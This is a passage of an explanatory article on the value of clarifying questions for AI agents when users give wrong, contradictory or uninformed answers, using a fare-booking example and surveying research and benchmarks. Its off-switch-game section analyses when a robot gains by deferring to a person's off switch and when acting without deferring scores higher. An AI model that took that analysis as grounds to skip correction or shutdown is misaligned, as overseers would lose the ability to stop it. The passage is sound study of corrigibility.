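Suppose the agent assumes every answer is correct (r̂ = 1) and gives the refundable fare a probability of 0.9, but its users answer correctly only 80% of the time. The agent predicts a gain of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which exceeds the 0.05 cost of asking, so it asks and books whatever the user replies. It is then right with probability 0.8, whereas its own guess would have been right with probability 0.9. The actual gain from following the answer is r − p = −0.1, or −0.15 after subtracting the cost of asking.

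Out of 100 such users, 10 want the cheapest fare, and 8 of them say so. Another 18 want the refundable fare but reply "cheapest" by mistake. By trusting these replies, the agent corrects 8 bookings and gets 18 wrong that it would otherwise have got right. When a user replies "cheapest", the probability that they want the cheapest fare is 8/26, or 31%, but the agent treats it as 100%.

| Agent's confidence in its guess (p) | Predicted gain, r̂ = 1 | Actual gain, r = 0.8 | Actual gain minus cost |
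|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.19 |

A wrong estimate of reliability often does no harm. At p = 0.7 the agent expects three times the gain it will get, but it is still right to ask. It makes a bad decision only when p plus the cost of asking falls between r and r̂, and it then loses at most r̂ − r. With equal stakes and a single question, an agent that overestimates accuracy by 0.1 loses at most 0.1 per request. When one mistake is worse than the other, this limit is multiplied by ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, the sum of the two actions' expected losses, which was 2.9 for the folder of old drafts.

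### Trusting answers too little

Now suppose the agent assumes r̂ = 0.65 when its users answer correctly 95% of the time. At p = 0.7 it calculates that asking has no value and books the refundable fare immediately, forgoing a net gain from asking of 0.95 − 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.20. If a company rule makes it ask anyway, the result is worse, because the user spends time on an answer that the agent ignores. Even after the reply "cheapest", it books the refundable fare, although the real probability that the user wants the cheapest is 0.89.

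Whether it is worse to trust the answers too much or too little depends on p, the probability that the agent's own guess is right. If answers are never worse than a coin toss, an agent that follows them blindly loses at most p − 0.5, not counting the cost of asking, and one that ignores them forgoes at most 1 − p. These limits are equal at p = 0.75, so distrust can do more harm when p is lower and blind trust can do more harm when it is higher.

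The difference can be much larger when the stakes are unequal. An agent that distrusts the user keeps the folder of drafts, which has an expected loss of 0.9 however valuable the drafts are. The expected loss from blind trust grows without limit as the drafts become more valuable. If the drafts were worth 200 instead of 20, an agent that obeyed users with r = 0.81 would have an expected loss of about 4.0, or 3.1 more than if it had kept the folder without asking.

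Trusting users' answers too little is also a harder mistake to discover than trusting them too much. An agent that acts on bad answers will hear from users who got the wrong tickets, but an agent that never asks gets no answers that could show it was wrong to distrust them.

### Deferring to a person who may be wrong

Research on AI safety has a formal model of the same problem. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. Waiting is thus a confirmation request whose answer the robot has agreed to obey. Its value, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

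Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information cannot hurt, because the person's decision tells the robot whether U is positive. But if the robot is already certain of U, any chance that the person will err makes waiting worse than acting.

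The game reproduces the fare result. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, with p at least one half, and the person judges it correctly with probability r. Then Δ equals r − p. It can be negative because a robot that waits must follow the person's answer, even a bad one.

The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

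For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the researchers derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how sharply the person's approval responds to the value of the action. The first term is what the robot gains because people tend to overrule bad actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

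A robot expects its action to be worth 1, and it can act now or wait for a decision from a person whose logistic errors lead them to block an action worth 1 about 27% of the time. If the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is 0.5, the action has only a 2% chance of being harmful, and waiting loses 0.23. With the same person but a standard deviation of 2, the chance of harm is 31%, and waiting gains 0.21.

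An agent can therefore go wrong by misjudging its own reliability as well as the user's. If the fare agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, an answer with r = 0.8 is worth +0.1 instead of −0.1, and the agent would be wrong to disregard it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inflating that uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates a person's utilities from stated preferences. It proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will keep deferring only if it is uncertain.

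### Learning from people with the wrong model of them

The off-switch game ends after one decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and uses the orders to work out what the person wants. The person's errors follow a logistic model. If the robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the orders, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if the person never errs. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by sometimes disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

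The researchers then gave the robot a wrong model, first by varying the error level it assumed. The effect depended on how the robot learned. A robot that looks only for the preferences that make the orders most probable takes the same actions whatever error level it assumes, because a wrong level scales all the inferred preferences by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The optimal robot also has beliefs from before the first order, and it needs the right error level to weigh the orders against them.

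The same is true of the fare agent. At p = 0.5 it should follow the reply whenever its estimate r̂ is above 0.5, so the exact estimate hardly matters. Always ignoring its earlier beliefs would make the agent robust to a wrong error rate, but it would then also follow the reply at p = 0.9 and lose 0.1 when r is 0.8.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, leaving features out of a robot's model of human preferences did more damage than adding irrelevant ones. Suppose a user picks an expensive, non-refundable ticket because it includes a suitcase. An agent that considers only price and refundability can't explain the choice, so it treats it as a mistake. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still gained the full advantage over simple obedience in the end. The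 researchers therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience and richer models until the models improve. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that machines are sometimes wrong too, and people should not accept their refusals in those cases.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results, one discouraging and one encouraging, about how much a small error in the assumed model of a person affects the preferences inferred from their behaviour. Both concern a learner that watches someone act and looks for the preferences that best explain what they do.

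The discouraging result covers problems with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose real preferences are far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the learner saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

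The encouraging result requires that behaviour respond to preferences in an orderly way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more attractive. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/k) · D

Here k is a constant that reflects how sharply behaviour depends on preferences, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed model predicts what the person does. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving D lowers the bound on the error by only about 30%.

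The bound guarantees nothing if the agent wrongly assumes perfect answers, because D is then infinite. For a user with r = 0.8, D is 0.04 if the agent assumes 0.9 and 0.43 if it assumes 0.99. If the agent assumes 1, the model rules out wrong answers, which this user gives one time in five.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in grid-based navigation tasks and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who cared too much about immediate rewards or who overestimated their control. They also collected games from 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour, the inferred preferences became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but they pooled all 10 players into one model, and the only unknown preference was where the player wanted to land.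 The theorem also concerns errors in preferences, and they note that in some environments a small error in preferences leads to a large loss.

### Computer-use agents and mistaken answers

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that recorded what happens when agents act on answers that conflict with the task. Nine models used a web browser to carry out 74 tasks, such as finding information, sending emails and booking trips. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played every user. It received the original instruction and one of 44 invented profiles, wrote the request in that person's words, and answered up to five questions. It was prompted to answer truthfully from the instruction, and to make up a plausible answer when the instruction didn't contain one.

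Agents rarely asked the user questions when the task was to find information. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of runs with an invented persona. When the task was to take an action, the share of runs in which agents asked ranged from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 609 questions the agents asked in all, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

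In 78% of their answers, the simulated users added details that were not in the task, and 9% of answers conflicted with the task. On a scale where 1 means that the agent met every requirement, runs with a conflicting answer averaged 0.14, while the other runs in which the agent asked a question averaged 0.29. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent passed without asking anything.

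The gap between 0.14 and 0.29 does not show how much the answers lowered scores, because agents asked more often on hard tasks, and a hard task may produce both a conflicting answer and a low score. The "which year?" failure is also partly an artefact of the test site, since a real person would probably give the current year too, and few real booking sites have their dates fixed in 2024. Still, the agent had evidence on the page that the answer could not be right for this site, and it followed the answer.

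A second experiment gives better evidence about cause. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again with the same opening requests, but made it ask at least one question before acting. On the 36 action tasks with the original, complete instruction, successes fell from 21 to 17. Five runs went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In the five failures, the simulated user added a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as the wrong year or a demand to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent obeyed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change just reaches zero, but the direction is what r − p predicts. When the request already says everything, p is close to 1, so an answer that the agent follows can hardly improve the result but can easily spoil it.

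Users can make an agent less successful without giving it false information. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for simulated users whose behavior a given agent handled badly. The search excluded users who changed the goal or the facts of the task. When agents worked with the selected users on new tasks, success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and subject area, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the drop ranged from 0.8 points for GLM-5.2 to 33.7 for GPT-5.4. Because the search kept the most troublesome users it found, these figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

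### Why a dismissal does less harm than a wrong answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their VOI agent with a sometimes inattentive simulated user, again on ambiguous factual questions. Each time the agent asked for clarification, the user had a 20% chance of brushing it off with one of four replies, such as "Just go with your best guess." The agent's answer model did not account for this behavior. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, the researchers then raised the rate in steps to 90%.

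At a rate of 20%, the VOI agent gave the most correct answers of the methods tested when its first answer ended the conversation. When the user could correct that answer, the agent came within 0.004 of the best score on Llama-3.1-8B with about half as many questions. At higher rates, only the VOI agent and a version that asks questions to reduce uncertainty were robust. The accuracy of agents that reason in text before each move declined visibly. One likely reason is that the two robust methods keep an explicit list of possible intents with a weight for each, and a reply such as "I don't remember exactly" changes those weights little.

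In the fare example, a dismissal is the milder failure because the agent then books the refundable fare, as it would have done without asking, and loses only the cost of the question. A confident wrong answer makes it switch to the wrong ticket. The table gives the gain from one question, before its cost, for an agent that has p = 0.7 and believes whatever the user tells it. In the table, every reply that is not bad is correct.

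| Share of bad replies | Bad replies are dismissals | Bad replies are confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.03 | −0.60 |

Dismissals can still outweigh the benefit of asking if the agent never learns to expect them. If it assumes after every dismissal that the next reply will be useful, it will keep asking. At a 90% dismissal rate, it will need ten questions on average to get a useful reply, losing 0.50 to gain 0.30. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues capped the number of questions in each conversation, which limits this loss. Their test does not cover the more dangerous failure, because all four replies are openly uninformative.

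### Repairing the answer model

The agent can correct a misjudged r by learning from experience. It can start with a rough estimate, say 8 correct answers out of an imaginary 10, and add each real answer once it learns whether that answer was correct. If 12 of the next 20 prove correct, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 20/30, or 0.67. But estimating an accuracy of 0.8 to within about 0.1 takes some 60 checked answers, and few people will answer 60 questions about fares. Pooling answers to the same type of question across many users is faster. It also fits the product-search study by Zou and colleagues, where errors varied more between questions than between people.

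An agent cannot determine how reliable its users' answers are just by counting replies. An agent with p = 0.9 that trusts its users completely expects 10% of them to reply "cheapest". If 26% do, r could be 0.8, or every answer could be correct and 26% of users could want the cheapest fare. To tell which, the agent must find out what some of the users really wanted.

Checking answers against records works immediately because it requires no learning. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, only the 26 "cheapest" replies in every 100 would change the booking. If the agent checked those against a reliable record, such as an employer's travel policy, it would switch for the 8 users who really want the cheapest fare and leave the other 18 alone. The gain from asking would rise from −0.10 to 0.08. But if looking up the record takes almost no effort, the agent should do that first and not bother the user. Records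 can also mislead, since the user may no longer want what they booked last year.

When the agent has neither experience nor records, it can still cap r̂ below 1. With a cap of 0.9 and a cost of 0.05 per question, it stops asking once p reaches 0.85, and its largest possible loss with users who are right 80% of the time falls from 0.20 to 0.10. In exchange, it skips some questions that would have been worth up to 0.10 with a perfect user. If the agent is unsure about r, it needs only r's average value to calculate what a single question is worth, so it treats equal chances of 1.0 and 0.6 as 0.8.

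None of these estimates helps if the agent's list of possible preferences is incomplete. To detect this, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. It infers preferences from each order and checks how often they would lead it to choose the ordered action. With a complete list, they should do so almost every time, so frequent failures suggest that something is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial did better than one without a trial when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

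## What should an agent make of answers that contradict each other?

An agent seldom learns for certain that a reply was wrong. More often, it has two replies that conflict. For example, a user clicks "refundable" when the agent asks about fares, and later asks for the cheapest ticket. Such a conflict could have four causes, and each calls for a different next step.

| Cause | What happened | Next step |
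|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The user clicked the wrong button once | Ask again |
| Persistent error | The user thinks "refundable" means "can be changed" | Ask in a way that avoids the misunderstanding |
| Preference that depends on context | The user wants refunds for work trips and low prices for holidays | Find out which kind of trip this is |
| Change of mind | The user's meeting is now confirmed, so a refund no longer matters | Follow the later reply |

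A persistent error produces the same wrong answer each time the same question is asked, so it leads to a contradiction only when rewording the question changes the answer.

How an agent should treat contradictory answers depends on how likely it is that the user's wish changed between them. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.7 probability that the user wants the refundable fare, and the user, whose replies match their wish 80% of the time, answers "refundable" and then "cheapest". If the wish hasn't changed, the replies cancel out and the refundable fare remains the better guess. If it may have changed, the later reply counts for more, and the agent should book the cheapest fare once the chance of a change exceeds about 13%. Two contradictory clicks ten seconds apart probably include a slip, whereas a reply that follows a change of travel dates may reflect a new wish.

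### Repeating the question

If each answer is right with probability 0.8 and errors are independent, three answers are all right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896, compared with 0.8 for a single answer. But if the user misreads the question the same way each time, all three answers are the same, and the majority is right with probability 0.8.

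Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, call these random and persistent errors. They consider random errors a natural assumption when many people vote, and persistent errors a natural one when a single person answers everything, as is the case for an agent with one user.

Real users probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a user misreads the question with probability 0.15 and then gives the wrong answer every time it is asked. A user who reads it correctly slips with probability 0.05 each time. A single answer is then right 0.85 × 0.95 = 81% of the time, about the same accuracy as the product-search shoppers. Repeating the question corrects the slips but not the misreadings, so accuracy can never exceed 85%.

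| Number of answers | Accuracy if errors were independent | Actual accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 95% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

An agent that assumes independence therefore overvalues the second question. With p = 0.7 and a first reply of "cheapest", it values asking again at 0.16, as in the earlier example. For this user the real value is 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 cost of asking. If the second reply is also "cheapest", the agent becomes 88% confident when it should be 68% confident.

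A second reply of "refundable" rules out a misreading, which would have produced the same reply twice, so one of the two replies was a slip. The next reply will be right 95% of the time, which makes a third question worth 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. Including the option of a third question raises the value of the second to 0.06, so the second is just worth asking after all.

Rewording the question helps only if it removes the cause of the error. Someone who misunderstands "refundable" will misread both "Should the ticket be refundable?" and "Do you need a refundable fare?" The question "If you cancelled, would you want your money back?" avoids the word. If nobody misreads that version, its answers are right 95% of the time, and asking it after a reply of "cheapest" is worth 0.31. In that case, the agent should have asked it first.

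Jamieson and Nowak handle contradictory answers by taking a vote over different questions. To learn whether someone ranks X above Y, they ask how each compares with other items. If the person prefers X to Z and Z to Y, that counts as a vote for X. The fare agent could ask the user to compare each of the two tickets with a third that can be changed for a fee. The researchers tested the method on people's judgements of how alike 100 sounds were, where no question could be repeated. It used 15% to 19% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings were inconsistent with about 30% of the judgements, compared with about 22% for a model fitted to all the data.

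Some systems repeat questions and discard answers that differ. *LevelFirst* (2026), which asks users how finely to sort a collection of images, includes such a check. Its test reversed simulated answers independently of each other, so it covered only random slips. If a user misread a question the same way each time, the check would discard some of the slips but keep the misreading, because the repeated answers would agree.

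When a person answers the same factual question twice, the errors are partly correlated. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, participants guessed eight percentages, such as the share of the world's airports in the United States, and then made a second, different guess. Averaging the two guesses reduced the mean squared error from 555 to 508 when the second guess came immediately, and from 542 to 447 when it came three weeks later. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced the mean squared error to below 300. Vul and Pashler's figures imply a correlation between the two errors of about 0.7 for immediate guesses and 0.55 after three weeks. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, confirmed that averaging helps both immediately and after three weeks. The delay makes averaging more useful, but few people will wait three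 weeks for a task such as booking a flight.

An agent can get a fresh answer more quickly by having the person approach the question differently. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes a study in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to date historical events, then to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was usually closer to the truth than the first, although researchers still dispute how robust such gains are. Averaging doesn't help people who barely vary their answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) trained participants to estimate the number of asterisks on a screen, and the participants' estimates became so uniform that averaging them no longer helped.

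### How often people give the same answer twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients' details stayed the same, but the researchers shuffled their order on the screen. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment answered each of the six repeated cases the same way every time.

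Other studies used a single repetition or a different kind of question:

- *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated a choice between two gambles that the person had found almost equally good.
- *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated a choice between two hypothetical treatment packages, with the option of declining both.
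- *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* asked people on two occasions whether they would want a test and how much they would pay for it.
- Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times.

| Repeated question | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Kidney patient, cases where nearly everyone agreed | 99% matched the person's usual choice |
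| Kidney patient, cases that divided people | 86–88% matched the person's usual choice |
| Two almost equal gambles | 70.8% of choices the same |
| Treatment packages | 57.9% of choices the same |
| Whether to have a cancer test | 47 of 48 people gave the same answer |
| Price band for the test | 58% of people chose the same band |
| Exact price for the test | 33% of people gave the same amount |
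| Film trailers | 35% of people never varied their ratings |

How consistently people answer a repeated question depends heavily on the kind of question. An agent learns little when a user names two different prices for the same ticket, because most people would vary the amount anyway. A change from yes to no is stronger evidence that something has happened, although almost everyone in the cancer study wanted the test, which made that question easy to answer consistently.

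Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy. If errors are independent, two answers to a two-way question agree with probability a = r² + (1 − r)², so an agent could work backwards:

r = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For the gambles, this gives r = 0.82. But the user who misreads the fare question 15% of the time gives matching replies 92% of the time. For that user, the formula gives r = 0.96, when the real figure is 0.81. An agent that estimates reliability by repeating questions will therefore trust its users too much.

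In the kidney study, the answers that varied were mostly close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic choice model to each person's decisions, and people were less consistent when the model gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 in the cases that divided people). People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case. In their product search, Zou and colleagues found no useful difference in response time between right and wrong answers. Both results make sense if people hesitate when they are torn but not when they have misunderstood, since a person who misreads a question has no reason to hesitate.

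### Cycles and preference reversals

A user's answers can conflict even when each one is deliberate. Suppose the cheapest ticket costs €100, a changeable one costs €115, and a refundable one costs €130. A user who ignores price differences below €20 prefers the refundable ticket to the changeable one, and the changeable one to the cheapest. Offered the refundable and the cheapest, the same user notices the €30 difference and picks the cheapest. The three choices form a cycle, even though the user correctly applied one simple rule each time.

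A logistic choice model gives each ticket a single value, so it can't reproduce a cycle. Each ticket has won one comparison and lost one, so the best fit gives all three the same value. An agent using this model would infer that the user doesn't care which ticket it books, and might pick the refundable one. The agent would miss the user's rule, and repeating the cycle wouldn't change the fit.

One cycle is weak evidence against the model, because a user who is indifferent between the tickets will make three choices that form a cycle 25% of the time. But under the logistic model, both directions round the cycle are equally likely whatever the tickets are worth, and the chance of four cycles in a row in the same direction is at most 1 in 2,048. An agent that sees this should stop treating the contradictions as noise. It could show all three tickets with their prices, or ask how much extra the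 user would pay to be able to cancel.

In a preference reversal, a person's preference changes with the kind of question asked. Psychologists first documented this with gambles around 1970. Many people chose the bet with the better odds but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Similarly, a traveller might choose the cheapest ticket when a refundable one costs €40 more, yet say that being able to cancel is worth €60. A model with one value for refundability would estimate a value between the two replies and treat the rest as error, because it cannot represent the effect of the question itself. The person may also be forming the preference while answering. The choice between real tickets at real prices is probably the better guide for the booking, because it is the decision the agent has to make.

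*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives a related example of a person who follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort probabilities. A system that assumes ordinary expected utility can classify this person's answers as inconsistent and rule out their true preferences, even though they answered every question correctly.

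### Preferences that vary and minds that change

Suppose 70% of a user's trips are for work, and the user always wants a refundable ticket for those and the cheapest ticket for the rest. An agent that ignores the purpose of each trip will find the user's answers contradictory and can never be more than 70% sure which ticket the user wants next. If it asks about the fare each time, it gains a net 0.25 per trip after subtracting the burden of asking. If it asks once what the choice depends on, it can look up the purpose of each later trip in the user's calendar and book the right ticket without asking again.

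*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found in simulations that variation in a person's preferences was harder to handle than errors in reporting them. When the simulated person weighed the options consistently but made errors in answering, choosing questions carefully worked better than choosing them at random. When the weights themselves fluctuated, choosing carefully gave almost no advantage.

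When a user changes their mind, the agent should drop the old answer instead of averaging it with the new one. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested what people want an assistant to do when this happens. Annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and picked the reply they preferred.

| What the assistant does | Preference settled | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
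|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Almost nobody wanted the assistant to keep acting on a preference that newer evidence had overturned. But only about a quarter wanted it to simply switch, and two thirds preferred a reply that asked, checked or left the choice open. The study also tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 52% of their replies after a preference was revised still acted mainly on the old one. The models did much better when they only had to choose among ready-made replies, picking a suitable one 84% of the time.

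Old answers can also make an agent perform worse on a task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks with checkable results into conversations in which the user revises the request. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations accumulated more withdrawn information. Agents did better when they were also given the correct final request, but still did worse than agents that had seen only that request.

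A plain statement from the user corrects many errors in which an agent relies on an outdated preference. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a life event changes what a simulated user wants, and the new preference comes up only indirectly in later conversations. GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference on 76 of the test questions. When the user added one sentence stating the change, it got 33 of those right, but 6 other answers went from right to wrong. An agent that suspects a change may gain a lot by asking about it directly.

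### How agents respond to contradictory users

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models with six types of simulated user. It continued each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with every type of user, which gave 6,120 dialogues. The models had to decide whether to answer or to ask another question. The paper counted answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking as correct after the other four kinds of reply. The averages below are over the ten models.

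| Type of user | Correct decision | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 66% | 37–97% |
| Vague | Ask | 77% | 37–96% |
| Off topic | Ask | 84% | 60–96% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 79% | 42–97% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 73% | 39–94% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 44% | 15–73% |

Models that score high with contradictory users do so partly because they tend to ask questions in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score with contradictory users (97%) and the worst with users who refused to answer (15%). Qwen-2.5-7B, which tended to answer regardless, had the worst score with contradictory users (42%) and the best with users who refused (73%). On average, the models kept asking questions more than half the time after the user had declined to answer.

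Luo and colleagues then built an agent that infers the type of user before deciding. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, average accuracy rose from 71% to 88%, and accuracy after refusals rose from 44% to 82%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 58% to 88%. Removing only the inference of user type from the Qwen version, while keeping the agent's other components, reduced average accuracy to 82% and accuracy with contradictory users from 92% to 72%. Real users may benefit less, because the agent chose from the same six types that the simulator was told to play.

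The scoring also treats every contradiction as a reason to ask. One of the researchers' examples is a user who writes "It's urgent. No rush actually." This user could easily have changed their mind, in which case the agent can follow the second sentence without asking.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (July 2026), Ta, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much such users lower an agent's score. Their benchmark gives an agent 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then deducts for the length of the agent's messages and for unhelpful exchanges. GPT-5 Nano simulated the users.

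| Model | User | Reward | Correct intent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 0.57 | 71% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 0.43 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 0.40 | 67% | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 0.56 | 77% | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 0.53 | 77% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 0.49 | 77% | 2.5 |

With contradictory users, Llama identified the intent almost as often as before but needed about 50% more turns. Qwen needed more than twice as many and still did slightly worse. Longer conversations account for over half of Qwen's lost reward and over three quarters of Llama's. Part of the remaining loss is automatic, because the benchmark deducts points whenever the user contradicts themselves. It also bases its penalty for longer conversations on the agent's words instead of the user's patience, so the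 extra questions could burden real users more or less than the scores suggest.

In both benchmarks, the user is a language model instructed to contradict itself. It has not misread anything, and no holiday or confirmed meeting prompted its second reply, so these results cannot show whether an agent can distinguish the four causes.

### Showing the contradiction, compromising or stopping

When the agent can't tell what caused the contradiction, it can show the user both replies: "You chose refundable earlier and cheapest just now. Has something changed?" The response may reveal a slip, a change of mind or a difference between trips. Asking "refundable or cheapest?" a third time wouldn't distinguish these. In the fare example, contradictory replies leave p at 0.7, and repeating the question to a user with r = 0.8 is worth 0.10. If seeing both replies makes the user right 95% of the time, showing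 them is worth 0.25, though the 95% is a guess. Showing both replies can also help with misreadings, because a user who sees them together may notice that one isn't what they meant.

An agent may not need to ask again if one action suits both answers. Suppose a changeable ticket is worth 0.85 to the user whichever fare they would have preferred. At p = 0.7, it beats the refundable fare, which has an expected value of 0.7. With only two tickets and answers that are right 81% of the time, another question was worth 0.11. Adding the changeable ticket lowers that to less than 0.04, because the agent would switch only if the user replied "refundable". This is below the 0.05 penalty for asking, so the agent should book the changeable ticket without another question.

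*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes a system whose designer sets a "budget" for the total inconsistency allowed across all answers. The system keeps every set of preferences that could explain the answers within that budget, and looks for a recommendation that works reasonably well under all of them. A larger budget protects against more errors but pushes the system towards safe choices that may be nobody's favourite. This caution makes more sense for deleting files than for picking a film.

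If no compromise exists, the agent should stop asking once no likely reply would change the booking. For the user who sometimes misreads the question, it should stop after two identical replies, because a different third reply would still leave the same fare ahead. The agent should also stop if the user refuses to answer, since a reply like "just book something" shows that the next question would burden the user more than the last. It can then book the fare the user more likely wants and state the assumption it made, as Luo and colleagues' agent does when some ambiguity remains.

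## What is a question worth when the user does not know the answer?

Some questions have a correct answer that the user doesn't know, such as the date of a conference they signed up for months ago or the voltage of a charger. In the fare example, suppose the refundable ticket (A) is right if the user's employer reimburses only refundable fares, and the cheapest ticket (B) is right otherwise. The agent still gives A a probability of 0.7, but some users have never read their employer's travel policy. When asked, they may admit this, guess, or tell the agent to decide.

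### Admitting ignorance and guessing

Suppose 60% of users know the policy and report it correctly 95% of the time. If the others say "not sure", the agent books A for them, as it would have done without asking. Only the users who know add any value:

VOI = 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.7) = 0.15

Now suppose the others pick an answer at random and the agent can't tell who is guessing. Accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so VOI falls to 0.77 − 0.7 = 0.07.

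Out of 100 users, 40 don't know the policy, and 28 of those need the refundable ticket. The agent would have booked all 28 correctly without asking, but when these users guess at random, 14 of them get the wrong ticket. Guessing corrects only 6 of the other 12 bookings. The net loss is 8 correct bookings per 100 users, which is the whole difference between 0.15 and 0.07.

A "not sure" button therefore doubles the value of this question. After the 0.05 cost of asking, it raises the net value from 0.02 to 0.10. If a share k of users know the answer and the question has some value without the button, the button adds

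(1 − k) × (p − ½)

The "I don't know" button adds nothing at p = 0.5, where the agent's guess, like an ignorant user's, is right half the time. The button matters more as the agent becomes more confident. At p = 0.8, the question is worth nothing if users who don't know the answer guess, but 0.09 if they say they don't know.

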